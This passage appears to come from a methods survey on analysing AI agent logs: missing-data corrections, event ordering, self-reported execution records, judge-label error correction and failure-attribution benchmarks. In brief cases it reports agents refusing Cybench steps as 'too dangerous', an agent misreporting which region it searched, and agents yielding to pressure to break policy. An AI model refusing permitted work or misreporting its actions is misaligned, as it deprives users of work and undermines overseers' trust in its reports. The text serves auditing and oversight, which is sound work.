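Close reading, replay and comparisons between runs all start from the records. If something influenced the agent but wasn't recorded, an investigator can miss it or blame something else. Kirgis and colleagues divide a run into inputs, execution and outputs, and the record of each part tends to have its own gaps.

### Inputs, execution and outputs

The inputs are everything the agent receives before it acts: the task, the tools, the stop conditions and any system prompts. An investigator wants the exact text the model read at each call, which may not be stored anywhere. The harness may keep the prompt template, the conversation and the retrieved documents separately, then shorten them to fit as it builds each request. The model provider may also add a hidden system prompt. Kirgis and colleagues describe an evaluation in which the benchmark's prompt called for the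 agent to abstain, while the scaffold's prompt encouraged it to return as much context as possible. The agent would appear to have ignored its instructions if an investigator had only the benchmark's prompt.

Logs can also lack the exact model version and the sampling settings, which control how random the model's word choices are. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, recorded runs through a proxy, a program between the agent system and the model that stores every request and response, including the sampling settings. Vispute and Kadam (2026), in *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents*, propose starting each record with the model's name, the prompt version and identifiers for the retrieved passages that reached the model. Neither method captures what a provider adds after the request arrives, or the hidden random state that makes exact replay difficult.

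During execution, the model writes, calls tools and reads the results in a loop. The harness usually records the calls and replies, but not the state of the systems behind the tools. In the refund run, that state includes the customer's full order history, which may have changed by the next day. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 90 studies and found that agent logs commonly include inputs, results and timing. Fewer logging methods capture the agent's stated reasoning, its permissions or the links between different agents' actions. Transcripts can also be incomplete or altered, which was a problem in the 2026 investigation of an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

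The outputs are the final submission, its grade and the reason the run stopped. Without the stop condition, an agent that ran out of time can look like one that gave up. The grade can also be wrong. Kirgis and colleagues report that overly strict ranges for numeric answers on the CORE-Bench benchmark led to a 17% underestimate of Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy. An investigator needs both the agent's answer and the accepted range to recognise such an error.

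An investigator's question determines how much of this context they need. The tool calls may be enough to show that an agent deleted a database, but only the full instructions can show whether it had permission. Kirgis and colleagues call missing context the most common obstacle to log analysis.

### Why entries go missing

Some information is missing from every run, but when an entry is missing from only some runs, what an analyst can do about it depends on why. Mohan and Pearl (2018), in *Graphical Models for Processing Missing Data*, represent the reasons in a missingness graph, a causal diagram in which an arrow runs from each cause to its effect. For every variable X with gaps, the graph has a second variable, R_X, which is 0 when the record contains X and 1 when it doesn't. The arrows into R_X show why values of X go missing. The analyst sees only the recorded version, X\*, which equals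 X when R_X = 0 and is blank when R_X = 1.

Statisticians distinguish three cases. The log examples here are invented.

| Name | What the gaps depend on | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Missing completely at random | Nothing | A faulty connection drops one log entry in a hundred, whatever it contains |
| Missing at random | Only factors that the log always records | To save space, the harness deletes three quarters of the tool results from long runs, and it records the length of every run |
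| Missing not at random | The missing value itself, or another factor with gaps | The harness holds its entries in memory, and a call that loads a huge file crashes the machine and erases its own entry along with the steps before it |

"Missing at random" is a confusing name, because the gaps are random only among runs with the same recorded factors. Such gaps bias a simple count, but the analyst can correct for them. Suppose the shop wants to know how often its agent gets a cut-off order list. Of 1,000 runs, 800 are short, with cut-off lists in 5% of them, and 200 are long, with cut-off lists in 30%. After the deletions, the log has results for all 800 short runs and 50 of the long ones. It contains 40 + 15 = 55 cut-off lists in 850 runs, or 6.5%. The correction weights each group by its share of all the runs, including those with deleted results:

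P(X = x) = Σ_z P(X\* = x | z, R_X = 0) P(z)

Here z is the length of the run. The formula gives 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 30% = 10%, which is the true rate. It works because, among runs of the same length, whether a list was deleted doesn't depend on what it contained, so the surviving lists are representative of the deleted ones.

### When an effect survives the gaps

Some quantities can still be recovered when a value affects whether it is missing. Suppose the timeouts that cut off an order list also tend to stop the harness from logging it. In 10,000 runs, 1,000 lists are cut off and 9,000 are full. The log keeps 40% of the cut-off lists and 90% of the full ones, while the payment system records every refund. As in the earlier example, the refund is wrong in 20% of runs with a cut-off list and 2% of runs with a full one.

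The log then has 400 cut-off lists, with 80 wrong refunds, and 8,100 full lists, with 162 wrong refunds. The failure rates are still 20% and 2%, because the chance of keeping an entry depends on the list but not on whether the refund was wrong. But the log understates the share of cut-off lists, at 400 out of 8,500, or 4.7%. Mohan and Pearl show how to recover a share like this one from an outcome that is recorded for every case. Of all the refunds, 3.8% were wrong. If p is the true share of cut-off lists, then 3.8% = 20% × p + 2% × (1 − p), so p is 10%.

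An analyst can use the complete rows to estimate P(Y | X, Z), the probability of outcome Y given suspected cause X and confounders Z, if Y is independent of every missingness variable given X and Z. This means that among runs with the same X and Z, which values are missing is unrelated to the outcome. The adjustment formula also requires P(z), the distribution of the confounders, which the analyst can often get from the benchmark's list of tasks. The result is a causal effect only if the other causal assumptions, such as those about confounding and consistency, also hold.

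The crash in the table violates the condition. Suppose that 1,000 runs load a whole file at once, and 300 of them crash the machine and lose their logs. Another 1,000 runs read the file in parts, and 100 of them crash but keep their logs. The surviving logs contain 700 runs that loaded the whole file, with no crashes, and 1,000 that read it in parts, with 100 crashes. Loading the whole file looks safe in these logs, although it caused crashes three times as often. Collecting more runs would not correct the error, because the same crashes would still destroy their logs.

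The developer can prevent this by having the harness write each call to disk before executing it. For runs already lost, the developer could reconstruct a random sample from the file server's own log. Mohan and Pearl mention a similar method from survey research, which is to follow up a random sample of the people who didn't respond.

All of this depends on drawing the right graph. Mohan and Pearl treat recoverability as a property of the question and the graph together, and although data can refute some graphs, they can't determine every arrow. Action logs have the further problem that a lost tool call usually leaves no row, whereas a student who skips a survey question leaves a blank. If the log loses a call to the re-check tool, the analyst will count the run among those that never used the tool, without knowing that anything is missing. Numbering the calls would at least make the gap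 visible.

### Time order between machines

Even a complete set of entries can give the wrong order of events, because the harness, the order system and the payment system may each use their own clock. Leslie Lamport's *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System* (1978) explains that two clocks never run at exactly the same rate, so they drift apart. An uncorrected clock can drift by about half a second in six days at an error of one part in a million, which Lamport considered typical of quartz clocks. Suppose the order system's log shows an employee correcting the customer's order at 14:03:07.1, and the harness's log shows the agent sending the refund at 14:03:07.3. If the order system's clock was half a second behind the harness's, the correction came after the refund and can't have influenced it.

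Lamport therefore defined an order that doesn't need clocks. Event a "happened before" event b, written a → b, in three situations:

- a and b are in the same process, and a comes first.
- a is the sending of a message, and b is the receipt of that message.
- A chain of such links leads from a to b.

Two events are concurrent if neither happened before the other. In the refund run, the order system sent the list, the harness received it and then sent the refund request, and the payment system received the request. The sending of the list therefore happened before the payment, even if the timestamps show a different order. The employee's correction happened before the refund only if a chain of messages connects them.

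Software can track this order with counters. Each message carries the sender's count, and the receiver moves its own count past that number. If a → b, then a has the lower count. But a lower count doesn't prove that a → b, because concurrent events can also have different counts.

In Lamport's "happened before" relation, a → b means that a could have causally affected b. The relation can rule out a cause but can't establish one. The customer's greeting and the cut-off list both happened before the refund, so the relation doesn't distinguish between them. If a single process carries out a whole run, every step happened before all the later ones, so the relation can't rule out any earlier step as a cause.

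Ruling out a cause also requires a record of every message. Lamport imagines a person who sends a request from one computer and then telephones a friend, who sends a second request from another. The computers may put the second request first because they have no record of the call. Agents have similar channels, such as a file that one agent leaves and another reads later. Wang and colleagues found that logs often describe each agent's activity in detail but don't consistently preserve the connections between agents.

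### What missing inputs cost

Chen and colleagues measured how missing information affects failure attribution. Their benchmark, TraceElephant, contains 220 failed runs from three systems. Captain-Agent assembles a team of agents for each task, Magentic-One has a fixed team under an orchestrator, and SWE-Agent is a single coding agent. Three people experienced in debugging such systems read the full records and labelled the responsible agent or component and the decisive step, defined as the point where failure became inevitable. Before they discussed their differences, their agreement (Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance) was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step.

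A judge then tried to find the same agent and step. In the main experiments, the judge was GPT-4o, a model from 2024. It could look up individual steps and had the task's correct answer or test results. Chen and colleagues removed the inputs to each step, the metadata (the task description, the agents' configuration and the system's design), or both.

| What the judge could read | Correct agent | Correct step |
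| --- | --- | --- |
| Everything | 66% | 30% |
| No metadata | 57% | 23% |
| No inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Neither, only outputs | 54% | 17% |

Removing only the inputs causes most of the loss. Without them, the judge can't tell whether an agent reasoned badly or received bad information. In the refund run, the outputs show that the agent refunded the wrong item, but the incomplete list appears only in the inputs to its next step.

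Chen and colleagues report that, compared with outputs alone, full records improve accuracy by 22% for finding the agent responsible for a failure and by 76% for finding the step. In percentage points the gains are about 12 and 13, so their conclusion that finding the step is more sensitive to missing information depends on using relative gains. The benefit may also be overstated because the human annotators had the inputs, and a judge with the same information is more likely to agree with their labels even when they are wrong.

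Even with the full record, the judge was wrong about the step in 70% of runs. Early errors were especially hard to find in Magentic-One, where the judge located 8% of the decisive steps in the first third of a run and 52% of those in the last third. Letting the judge rerun the system from a suspected step, with a changed input, raised overall step accuracy only from 30.3% to 33.3%. A newer model might do better with the same records, but it would still lack any inputs that weren't stored. An earlier benchmark, Who&When, includes only the agents' outputs, and Chen and colleagues judge that at least 21% of its 184 failures can't be reliably attributed from those outputs.

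### Records the agent fills in about itself

Even a log that records every input doesn't show why an agent acted. In Vispute and Kadam's example, an agent investigating failed database connections might check the listener (the service that accepts connections) because its plan covers every layer in turn or because it noticed a clue in an error message. The tool call is the same either way. Their proposed Agent Execution Record has the agent state its reasons in fixed fields as it works, so that analysts can compare those reasons across many runs.

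At each step the agent fills in its intent (why it chose the action), its observation (what it concludes from the result) and its inference (how that changes its strategy). In the example, the intent is to find the failing machine, the observation is that the listener on one machine is down, and the inference is that this explains the failed connections but isn't the root cause. The agent also records each version of its plan with the reason for any change. At the end it writes a verdict with a confidence score, the supporting steps and the explanations it rejected.

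All of these fields are self-reports, so they may not reflect the agent's actual reasons. Vispute and Kadam add that an agent may fill them with plausible but empty text, and that asking for them often improves the agent's responses. If so, keeping the record changes the behaviour it describes, and what analysts learn from these runs may not apply to agents that don't fill in the fields.

The tool calls are easier to check, because independent software can record them at the transport layer, where requests pass between the agent and its tools. In Vispute and Kadam's design, one program copies every request to a tool server and every response, another logs shell commands before they run, and a third records file changes. The agent can read these logs but can't modify them. After the run, a script compares them with the agent's own record to find calls the agent left out, calls it reported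 but never made, and differences in the tool's name or inputs. It uses these to calculate a fidelity score between 0 and 1. The comparison would catch one error they describe, in which an agent reported searching the Montreal region while its call specified Ashburn. Wang and colleagues found only a few approaches that combine records from inside the agent's software with records from its boundary.

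The Montreal case also shows that the check can establish little about an agent's reasons. The agent may have meant to search Montreal and put the wrong region in the call, or it may have chosen Ashburn and described the search wrongly. A match is no more conclusive, since an agent that says it wants to rule out a network fault and then runs a network test could have run it for another reason. The logs probably miss some actions too. If the agent starts a Python script, the shell log contains the command but not the network requests the script makes. Vispute and Kadam plan to have experts rate stated intents on 50 sampled steps, but they have not yet reported those ratings or a distribution of fidelity scores.

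The refund run could get a perfect fidelity score if the agent reported all its calls correctly, even if it gave the wrong reason for the refund.

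## Turning free text into data

A script can compare tool calls because they have fixed names and inputs, but most of a transcript is free text. To find out whether agents that ignore the policy fail more often, an analyst first has to label each transcript yes or no for whether the agent ignored the policy. Errors in those labels can make an effect appear where there is none or hide a real one.

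### From a broad question to a rubric

"Why did the agent fail?" is too broad to label. In *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) advise breaking it into narrower questions with visible signals. For example, to check whether an agent failed because a tool was missing, an analyst can search for errors such as "command not found". Refusals are harder to find because models word them in many ways. When a model did unexpectedly badly on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity challenges, the researchers read low-scoring transcripts and found agents that called a step "too dangerous" or stopped halfway. They then searched for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry", which found a few refusals but missed others.

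When keywords fail, analysts usually write a rubric, a set of instructions for deciding whether a transcript belongs in a category. Kirgis and colleagues set out four principles for this kind of work:

- Decide what the labels are for.
- Confirm that the log contains everything the judge needs.
- Refine the rubric on example transcripts, then check the judge's labels against people's labels on transcripts held out from that process.
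- Compare how common the label is among failed and successful runs, then calculate risk ratios with suitable controls, and make causal claims only with an experimental or pseudo-experimental design.

Which errors matter depends on how the data will be used. A developer looking for agents that deleted a database can tolerate false alarms, because people can check each one, but needs to catch every real case. False alarms and missed cases both distort an estimate of how much a behaviour raises the failure rate.

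### The τ-Bench Airline rubric

Kirgis and colleagues used this procedure to find the 25 faulty tasks in τ-Bench Airline. They looked for tasks that agents almost never solved and on which more capable agents did relatively worse, and used what they found to write a rubric. It tells the judge to work through five steps:

1. Check that the benchmark marked the run as failed.
2. Check that the agent obeyed the written policy.
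3. Check that it reasonably followed the user's instructions.
4. Look for a fault in the benchmark, such as an answer key that contradicts the policy or the database, or instructions with several reasonable readings.
5. Report a benchmark fault only if the run passes all these checks and the fault best explains the failure.

GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 applied the rubric, and people then checked every task. In the table, the people's labels count as correct. The last row comes from a separate manual check by researchers at Amazon AGI.

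| Labels from | Tasks flagged | Faulty tasks found (of 25) | Sound tasks flagged (of 25) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 35 | 23 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33 | 24 | 9 |
| Amazon AGI | 24 | 20 | 4 |

The judges found nearly all the faults but also flagged many sound tasks. Based on GPT-5's labels alone, the share of faulty tasks would have been 70% instead of 50%. The reference labels are uncertain too. The two manual checks agreed on only 41 of the 50 tasks, and Kirgis and colleagues did their check after the judges had produced a first set of flags, so those flags may have influenced them.

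The rubric can find tasks that fail correct work but not tasks that pass incorrect work, because it is applied only to failed runs. This limit matters because dropping the 25 faulty tasks nearly doubled the average score. The scores before and after imply that agents averaged 1.6% on those tasks. Dropping any 25 tasks that agents nearly always fail would have had a similar effect, so the case for the higher score depends on the manual evidence that each task was faulty.

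Another of their rubrics builds a causal claim into the label. On 13 of the sound tasks, the simulated customer pushes the agent to break the policy, and the judge has to decide whether persuasion caused any violation. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had similar benchmark scores, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in. The rubric counts a violation as caused by persuasion if it grants what the customer wanted and comes after the pressure, but some agents might have granted the same request without pressure. "Violation after pressure" would be a safer label, and comparison runs with a less insistent customer could then show what the pressure changed.

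### What label errors do to a rate

A judge's sensitivity is how often it flags runs that contain the behaviour, and its specificity is how often it leaves the other runs unflagged. Suppose 50 of 1,000 runs (5%) contain a policy violation, and the judge has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. It flags 40 of the 50 runs with a violation and 95 of the 950 without one. The judge labels 89.5% of all runs correctly, but its flags give a violation rate of 13.5% instead of 5%, and only 40 of the 135 flags, about 30%, are right.

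If θ is the true rate, the judge reports

apparent rate = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives

θ = (apparent rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, this is 0.035 / 0.7, or 5%. Rogan and Gladen published the correction in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to LLM judges. The analyst estimates sensitivity and specificity from a calibration set, a sample of transcripts that people have also labelled.

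A small calibration set may leave the corrected rate very uncertain. If people label 100 runs without a violation and the judge clears 90 of them, its true specificity could plausibly be anywhere from 83% to 94%. Even if the sensitivity is known exactly, the corrected rate then ranges from below zero to about 10%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that the correction becomes unstable when its denominator is small. The denominator is 0.7 in the example but only 0.44 for GPT-5's labels on τ-Bench Airline. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) accounts for this uncertainty by redrawing the data and both error rates 10,000 times and applying the correction each time.

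The choice of transcripts for people to check also affects the estimates of sensitivity and specificity. Kirgis and colleagues recommend a balanced sample from each class. If people check 50 flagged and 50 unflagged runs from the example, they can expect to find about 15 violations among the flagged runs and fewer than one among the unflagged. Calculated directly from these 100 runs, sensitivity would be 96% and specificity 58%. To recover the true values of 80% and 90%, the analyst has to weight the two groups by their sizes in the full data, 135 flagged runs and 865 unflagged.

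A low reported failure rate does not show that failures are rare if the judge misses most of them. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines a judge for deployed agents that carry out transactions and finds that the judge caught only about a fifth of the failure patterns. The paper argues that even a reported rate of 0% puts no limit on the true rate without independent human data. This is reasonable, since the judge may miss a certain kind of failure every time.

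### Errors that depend on the outcome

Label errors also distort comparisons. Suppose violations actually occur in 20% of failed runs and 5% of successful ones. The judge from the example would report them in 24% and 13.5%, reducing the risk ratio from 4 to 1.8. This assumes that the judge's error rates are the same in both groups. If they differ, its labels can show a difference where none exists.

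A judge that is told which runs failed may flag violations in them more readily. Suppose 20% of failed runs and 20% of successful runs contain a violation, and the judge catches 80% of these in each group. Among runs without a violation, it wrongly flags 30% of the failed ones but only 10% of the successful ones. It would then report violations in 40% of failed runs and 24% of successful runs, although the true rate is the same.

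| Runs | Real violations flagged | False alarms | Reported rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Failed | 0.8 × 20% = 16% | 0.3 × 80% = 24% | 40% |
| Successful | 0.8 × 20% = 16% | 0.1 × 80% = 8% | 24% |

The reported risk ratio is 1.67, but the true ratio is 1. Collecting more runs would only make the analyst more confident in the wrong ratio.

Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, gives a formula for this distortion. In each group, the bias is

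b = false-positive rate × (1 − true rate) − false-negative rate × true rate

The reported difference between two groups equals the true difference plus the difference in their biases. Here the bias is 20 points for failed runs and 4 for successful ones, so the difference in bias accounts for the whole 16-point gap.

Crayton's own data show that a good overall score for the judge doesn't rule this out. He asked six models about invented cities, films and scientists, then tested whether different follow-up prompts led to more unsupported claims. An automatic scorer, which used a language model for ambiguous answers, had an F1 score (a combination of precision and sensitivity) of 0.916 on a balanced sample of 288 answers, but its false-positive rate ranged from 2.6% to 33.3% depending on the prompt. By the scorer's labels on 300 matched cases, a prompt expressing confidence in the model's knowledge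 raised unsupported claims by 9.3 points over a neutral prompt. With the reference labels, the increase was 2.3 points and its interval included zero.

The reference labels came from another language model, Mistral Large 3, so they may also be wrong. The balanced sample had only 48 answers per prompt, and the differences in false-positive rates were not statistically significant. In the matched comparison, which is stronger evidence, the scorer overstated the effect by 7.0 points relative to the reference labels, with an interval from 1.3 to 12.8. Crayton's groups were prompts rather than failed and successful runs, but the same formula applies to both.

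The obvious remedy is to hide the outcome by removing the grade, the final test results and any later explanation before the judge reads the transcript. People who provide reference labels shouldn't see the outcome either. Kirgis and colleagues say they withheld the result from their judges, but the first step in their published rubric is to check that the run failed. That check makes sense for finding tasks with unfair grades, but because only failed runs can receive the faulty-task label, the labels can't be used to test whether faulty tasks fail more often.

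Hiding the outcome doesn't always work, because the transcript may reveal it. In the refund run, the customer might write back to complain that she got money for the lamp. If the behaviour of interest comes early, the analyst can cut the transcript before the outcome becomes visible. Otherwise, a narrow question such as "Did the agent ask which order she meant?" leaves the judge less room for interpretation than "Did the agent handle the request carelessly?" The analyst can also check how much the outcome affects the labels by having the judge label the same transcripts twice, once with a note that the run succeeded and once with a note that it failed.

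If some influence remains, the analyst can correct each group with its own error rates. In the example, this gives (0.40 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.70 − 1) = 20% for failed runs and (0.24 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.90 − 1) = 20% for successful ones. But both groups need enough reference labels. Crayton tried such a correction with 48 labelled answers per prompt. The difference was 7.0 points according to the reference labels, while the corrected estimate was 3.2 points, with an interval from −14.6 to 19.7.

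### Categories found in the transcripts that test them

Analysts usually find their categories by reading some of the transcripts. In *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts*, Egami, Fong and colleagues (2018) call the rule that assigns texts to categories the codebook function, and they identify two problems with using the same texts to develop this function and to estimate an effect. A rubric and its judge together are one example of a codebook function.

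The more familiar problem is overfitting. Suppose an analyst comes up with 20 categories, none of them related to failure. If the analyst tests them on new runs at the usual 5% level, and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false finding is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Testing them on the original runs is worse, since the analyst may have chosen the categories because they seemed to separate the failures from the successes in those runs.

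The other problem arises even if the analyst never searches for a striking result. Egami and colleagues imagine an experiment in which four people each write a short text. With the treatment, two would write about candidates' morals and the other two about polarisation. Without it, the first pair would write about taxes and the second about immigration. If chance assigns the treatment to the first pair, the analyst sees texts about morals and immigration and creates those two categories. If it goes to the second pair, the categories are taxes and polarisation. One person's measured outcome therefore depends on who else got the treatment. This violates the assumption of no interference, even though the people never influenced one another.

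Their solution is to divide the texts at random, half and half by default. The analyst uses the training half to find the categories, refine and validate the rubric, and settle the analysis plan, then applies the rubric once to the test half. Changing the rubric after seeing the test results would bring both problems back. With agents, it makes sense to keep all runs of a task in the same half, because otherwise the rubric could rely on details of tasks that appear in both. Splitting the texts leaves less data for the final estimate.

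When the text is the suspected cause, features that the categories leave out may also affect the outcome, and splitting the data doesn't solve this problem. Egami and colleagues give the example of candidate biographies that mention military service. If one also says that the candidate was dishonourably discharged, the category "military service" leaves out something that probably matters to readers. Similarly, a developer who compares system prompts that ask for speed with prompts that don't has to make sure that the two sets don't also differ in how clearly they state the refund policy.

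### Controls taken from later text

The agent noted the order number after reading the cut-off list, so adjusting for that number hid most of the list's effect. Analysts can easily make the same mistake with text. Suppose they control for task difficulty by asking a judge to read each transcript and rate the task as easy or hard. The judge will probably rate a task as hard when the agent visibly struggles, even if the suspected cause made it struggle.

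In this invented example, all the tasks are equally difficult and half the runs, chosen at random, get a cut-off list. The judge rates 60% of the runs with a cut-off list as hard, compared with 20% of the runs with a full list. In both groups, 50% of the runs rated hard and 10% of those rated easy fail. The overall failure rate is 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 10% = 34% with a cut-off list and 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 10% = 18% with a full one. But among runs with the same rating, the failure rate is the same with either list, so an analyst who adjusts for the rating will wrongly conclude that the cut-off list is harmless and blame difficult tasks.

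To avoid this, the judge should rate difficulty from the task description alone, or from the transcript up to the suspected cause. The same applies to an automatic summary of the transcript or any other measure used as a control.

### Combining judge labels with expert labels

Labels from a judge are cheap but biased, and labels from experts are more accurate but expensive. Design-based supervised learning, which Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, introduced, combines the two. The judge labels every transcript, and experts label a random sample. The analyst then gives each transcript a corrected value:

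Ỹ = m + (R / π)(Y − m)

Y is the expert's label, and R is 1 if an expert labelled the transcript and 0 if not. π is the probability of choosing that transcript for an expert, and m is a prediction of the expert's label from the judge's label and other recorded information. The analyst fits the prediction model on other transcripts so that it can't memorise the answers. The simplest choice for m is the judge's label.

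Suppose the judge from the earlier example flags 1,350 of 10,000 runs. Experts label 1,000 runs chosen at random, so π is 0.1, and find 95 false alarms and 10 missed violations. The formula changes the label of each false alarm to 1 + 10 × (0 − 1) = −9 and of each missed violation to 0 + 10 × (1 − 0) = 10. It leaves the judge's label unchanged on all other runs. The total is 1,350 − 950 + 100 = 500, or 5% of all runs, which is the true rate. A value of −9 is meaningless for a single run, but the average comes out right because each checked run also stands for nine unchecked ones.

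The analyst can use these values as the outcome in a regression, for instance to compare failed runs with successful ones. The judge need not be equally accurate in both groups, because the experts' sample covers both. A better judge makes the intervals narrower, but they are valid in large samples even with a poor one. The analyst can also send difficult transcripts to experts more often, as long as every transcript has a known, nonzero chance of selection.

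In a simulation by Egami and colleagues, labels with 90% accuracy produced 95% confidence intervals that contained the true value only 40% of the time. They also tested, on real texts, a method that combines a model's labels with expert labels. One set had 500 texts about misinformation, which the language model flan-ul2 labelled with 77.6% accuracy. Shares estimated from its labels alone were off by 9.0 percentage points, and the intervals almost never contained the true value. With 100 expert labels, the method removed the bias, and its intervals contained the true value 96% of the time. The method's typical error was 4.3 points, compared with 5.0 for the 100 expert labels alone, so the model's labels added only a modest amount of information.

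In this form, the method requires the text label to be the outcome of the regression, but in log analysis the label is often the suspected cause. For a simple comparison, the analyst can estimate how common the behaviour is among failed runs and among successful runs, then use Bayes' rule to calculate the failure rate with and without it. Adjusting for confounders is more complicated.

The method also depends on the experts being right, and the two manual checks of τ-Bench Airline show that they may not be. Chew and Williams (2026), in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, extend the method to projects in which ordinary annotators label a sample and an adjudicator reviews only part of it. They apply the correction twice, first using the adjudicator's decisions to correct the annotators' labels and then using the corrected labels to correct the automatic ones. In their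 tests, this reduced the error by 10–17% compared with using only the adjudicated labels, as long as the annotators' labels were informative. The adjudicator has to review some cases on which the annotators agree, because they may have made the same mistake.

### How much the choice of judge matters

Different judges, or different prompts for the same judge, can lead to different conclusions from the same texts. *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happens in social science. The researchers had 18 models label texts for 37 tasks, such as identifying political positions in party manifestos, and used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses about differences between groups. They counted a conclusion as wrong if the same test on human labels found a different result for whether the difference was significant or for its direction.

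The error rate was about 31% for the largest models and 50% for the smallest. These figures give equal weight to hypotheses with and without a real difference. Missing a real difference was more common than finding a false one. Errors were most frequent near the threshold for statistical significance, where the rate approached 70%. A researcher who wanted a particular result could usually get it by choosing among the tested models and prompts. For 94.4% of the hypotheses with no real difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a false finding, and for 68.3% of those with a real difference, at least one reversed its direction.

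More expert labels help, but Baumann and colleagues found that statistical corrections such as design-based supervised learning increased the share of missed effects by up to 60 percentage points while bringing false findings down to the expected level. Using 100 human labels alone gave a false-positive rate of about 10%, compared with 30–40% for mixing human and model labels without a correction.

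Baumann and colleagues tested GPT-4o and models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, and limited each answer to 20 tokens, which left almost no room for reasoning. Newer judges may well do better on the same texts, but agent transcripts are much longer, so we can't assume the 31% applies to log analysis. Crayton's study suggests that the choice of labeler still matters in 2026. When he had Claude Sonnet 5 label the 288 answers that the automatic scorer had labeled, the two disagreed on about one in ten. Baumann and colleagues recommend choosing the model and prompt before the analysis and reporting every combination tried.

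## Finding the decisive step by reading a failed run

Labels on many transcripts can show which behaviours correlate with failure, but a developer who has to repair an agent usually wants to know the step where one particular run went wrong. The easiest way to look for that step is to have a person or a judge read the transcript and name it.

### The Who&When benchmark

In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang and colleagues (2025) defined this task in the form that most later work uses. Given a failed run by a team of agents, a judge must name the responsible agent and the decisive step, which is the earliest step whose correction alone would have turned the failure into a success. Their benchmark, Who&When, contains 184 failed runs labelled by human experts. Software assembled the team in 126 of the runs, and developers designed it by hand in the other 58.

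Zhang and colleagues tried three procedures:

- All at once: the judge reads the whole log and names an agent and a step.
- Step by step: the judge reads from the beginning, says after each step whether it was the decisive error, and stops at the first yes.
- Halving: the judge says which half of the log contains the error, then which half of that half, until one step remains.

The procedures differ in how much reading they require and in how they go wrong. For a log of 64 steps, reading it all at once takes one call. Reading step by step can take 64 calls, and if each call includes everything so far, the judge processes 2,080 steps in total. Halving takes six calls and 126 steps, but the judge can't recover from a wrong choice. If each choice is right 90% of the time, all six are right only 53% of the time. Step-by-step reading can end too early, at a harmless slip near the beginning.

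The best procedure named the right agent in 53.5% of runs. All-at-once reading was better at finding the agent, while step-by-step reading was better at finding the step. The best step accuracies were 25.5% for the automatically assembled teams and 8.8% for the hand-designed ones. Later methods have raised these to 52% and 28%, which *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) gives as the best published figures.

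### Errors planted in successful runs

The experts who labelled Who&When had to judge from the log what a correction would have done. *Who&When Pro* (Liu, Xi and colleagues, 2026) gets its labels from an intervention instead. The researchers take a successful run, replay it exactly up to a chosen step, inject an error there and let the agent continue. As *ReCast* (2026) explains, they keep the run only if it now fails, and the label is the step where they injected the error. This produced 12,326 failed runs from 26 benchmarks and 15 agent frameworks, with 18 kinds of error.

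These labels have much better causal support than an expert's opinion, because each run succeeded without the error and failed with it. They still aren't certain, because an agent that continues from the same point may fail by chance. If 10% of continuations would fail with no error added and 50% fail with one, up to a fifth of the failures the researchers keep would have happened anyway.

In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) tested three current judges on 311 of these runs, in which an agent called ALFAgent plays a text game about household tasks. GPT-4.1 found the planted step in 58.8% of runs, Claude Sonnet 5 in 57.2% and o3 in 56.3%. A judge should have to compare steps to find such an error. In one run, the agent declares a book ready to be placed, although an earlier step shows that it hasn't found the book.

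But a method can score well on these runs without comparing steps. Xu and Gao trained a simple word-frequency classifier that scores each step on its own and picks the one with the highest score. It found the planted step in all 311 ALFAgent runs. In 3,276 runs from another system, smolagents, it found 95% of the planted steps from the reasoning text alone. The researchers plant an error by adding an instruction to the agent's prompt, and the step written under that instruction is evidently worded differently from the others. In 310 of the 311 ALFAgent runs, the agent's reasoning also stops at the planted error, so simply picking the last step with reasoning is right 99.7% of the time.

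The three off-the-shelf judges didn't rely on the second clue. When Xu and Gao filled in task-related reasoning after the error, GPT-4.1 lost 4 points and Claude Sonnet 5 lost 9. Judges they had fine-tuned on the benchmark's labels used the clue, scoring at least 99.7% on the original runs but losing 31 to 99 points on the altered ones. A developer who chose a judge by its benchmark score would have picked one of the fine-tuned ones.

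All three off-the-shelf judges relied heavily on what the agent had written about its own thinking. Their accuracy fell by 42 to 46 points without it. So a judge's verdict often depends partly on the agent's self-report.

Skill at finding planted errors may not carry over to failures that agents produce by themselves. AFTraj, another benchmark that Xu and Gao audited, has 108 planted and 55 natural failures. A classifier that sees only the words of the current turn was right on 66% of the planted failures and 20% of the natural ones. GPT-4.1 had the same overall score, 50.3%, but was right on 48% of the planted failures and 55% of the natural ones. The type of task explains some of the gap between planted and natural failures, since every coding failure is planted and most of the natural failures come from agentic tasks. On agentic tasks alone, the classifier's gap shrank from 46 points to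 12.5, with an interval that included zero.

### Predicting a counterfactual from the text

By definition, whether a step was decisive depends on how the run would have ended if that step had been different, which no transcript shows. Pakhomov and Nijkamp point out that methods in this field often define the step this way but leave the judge to imagine the alternative outcome. They quote one such method, AgentLocate, whose judge "approximates this criterion by reasoning over the logged trajectory". *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) similarly prompts its judge to consider whether the run could have succeeded without the error, and to prefer the earliest of several similar candidates.

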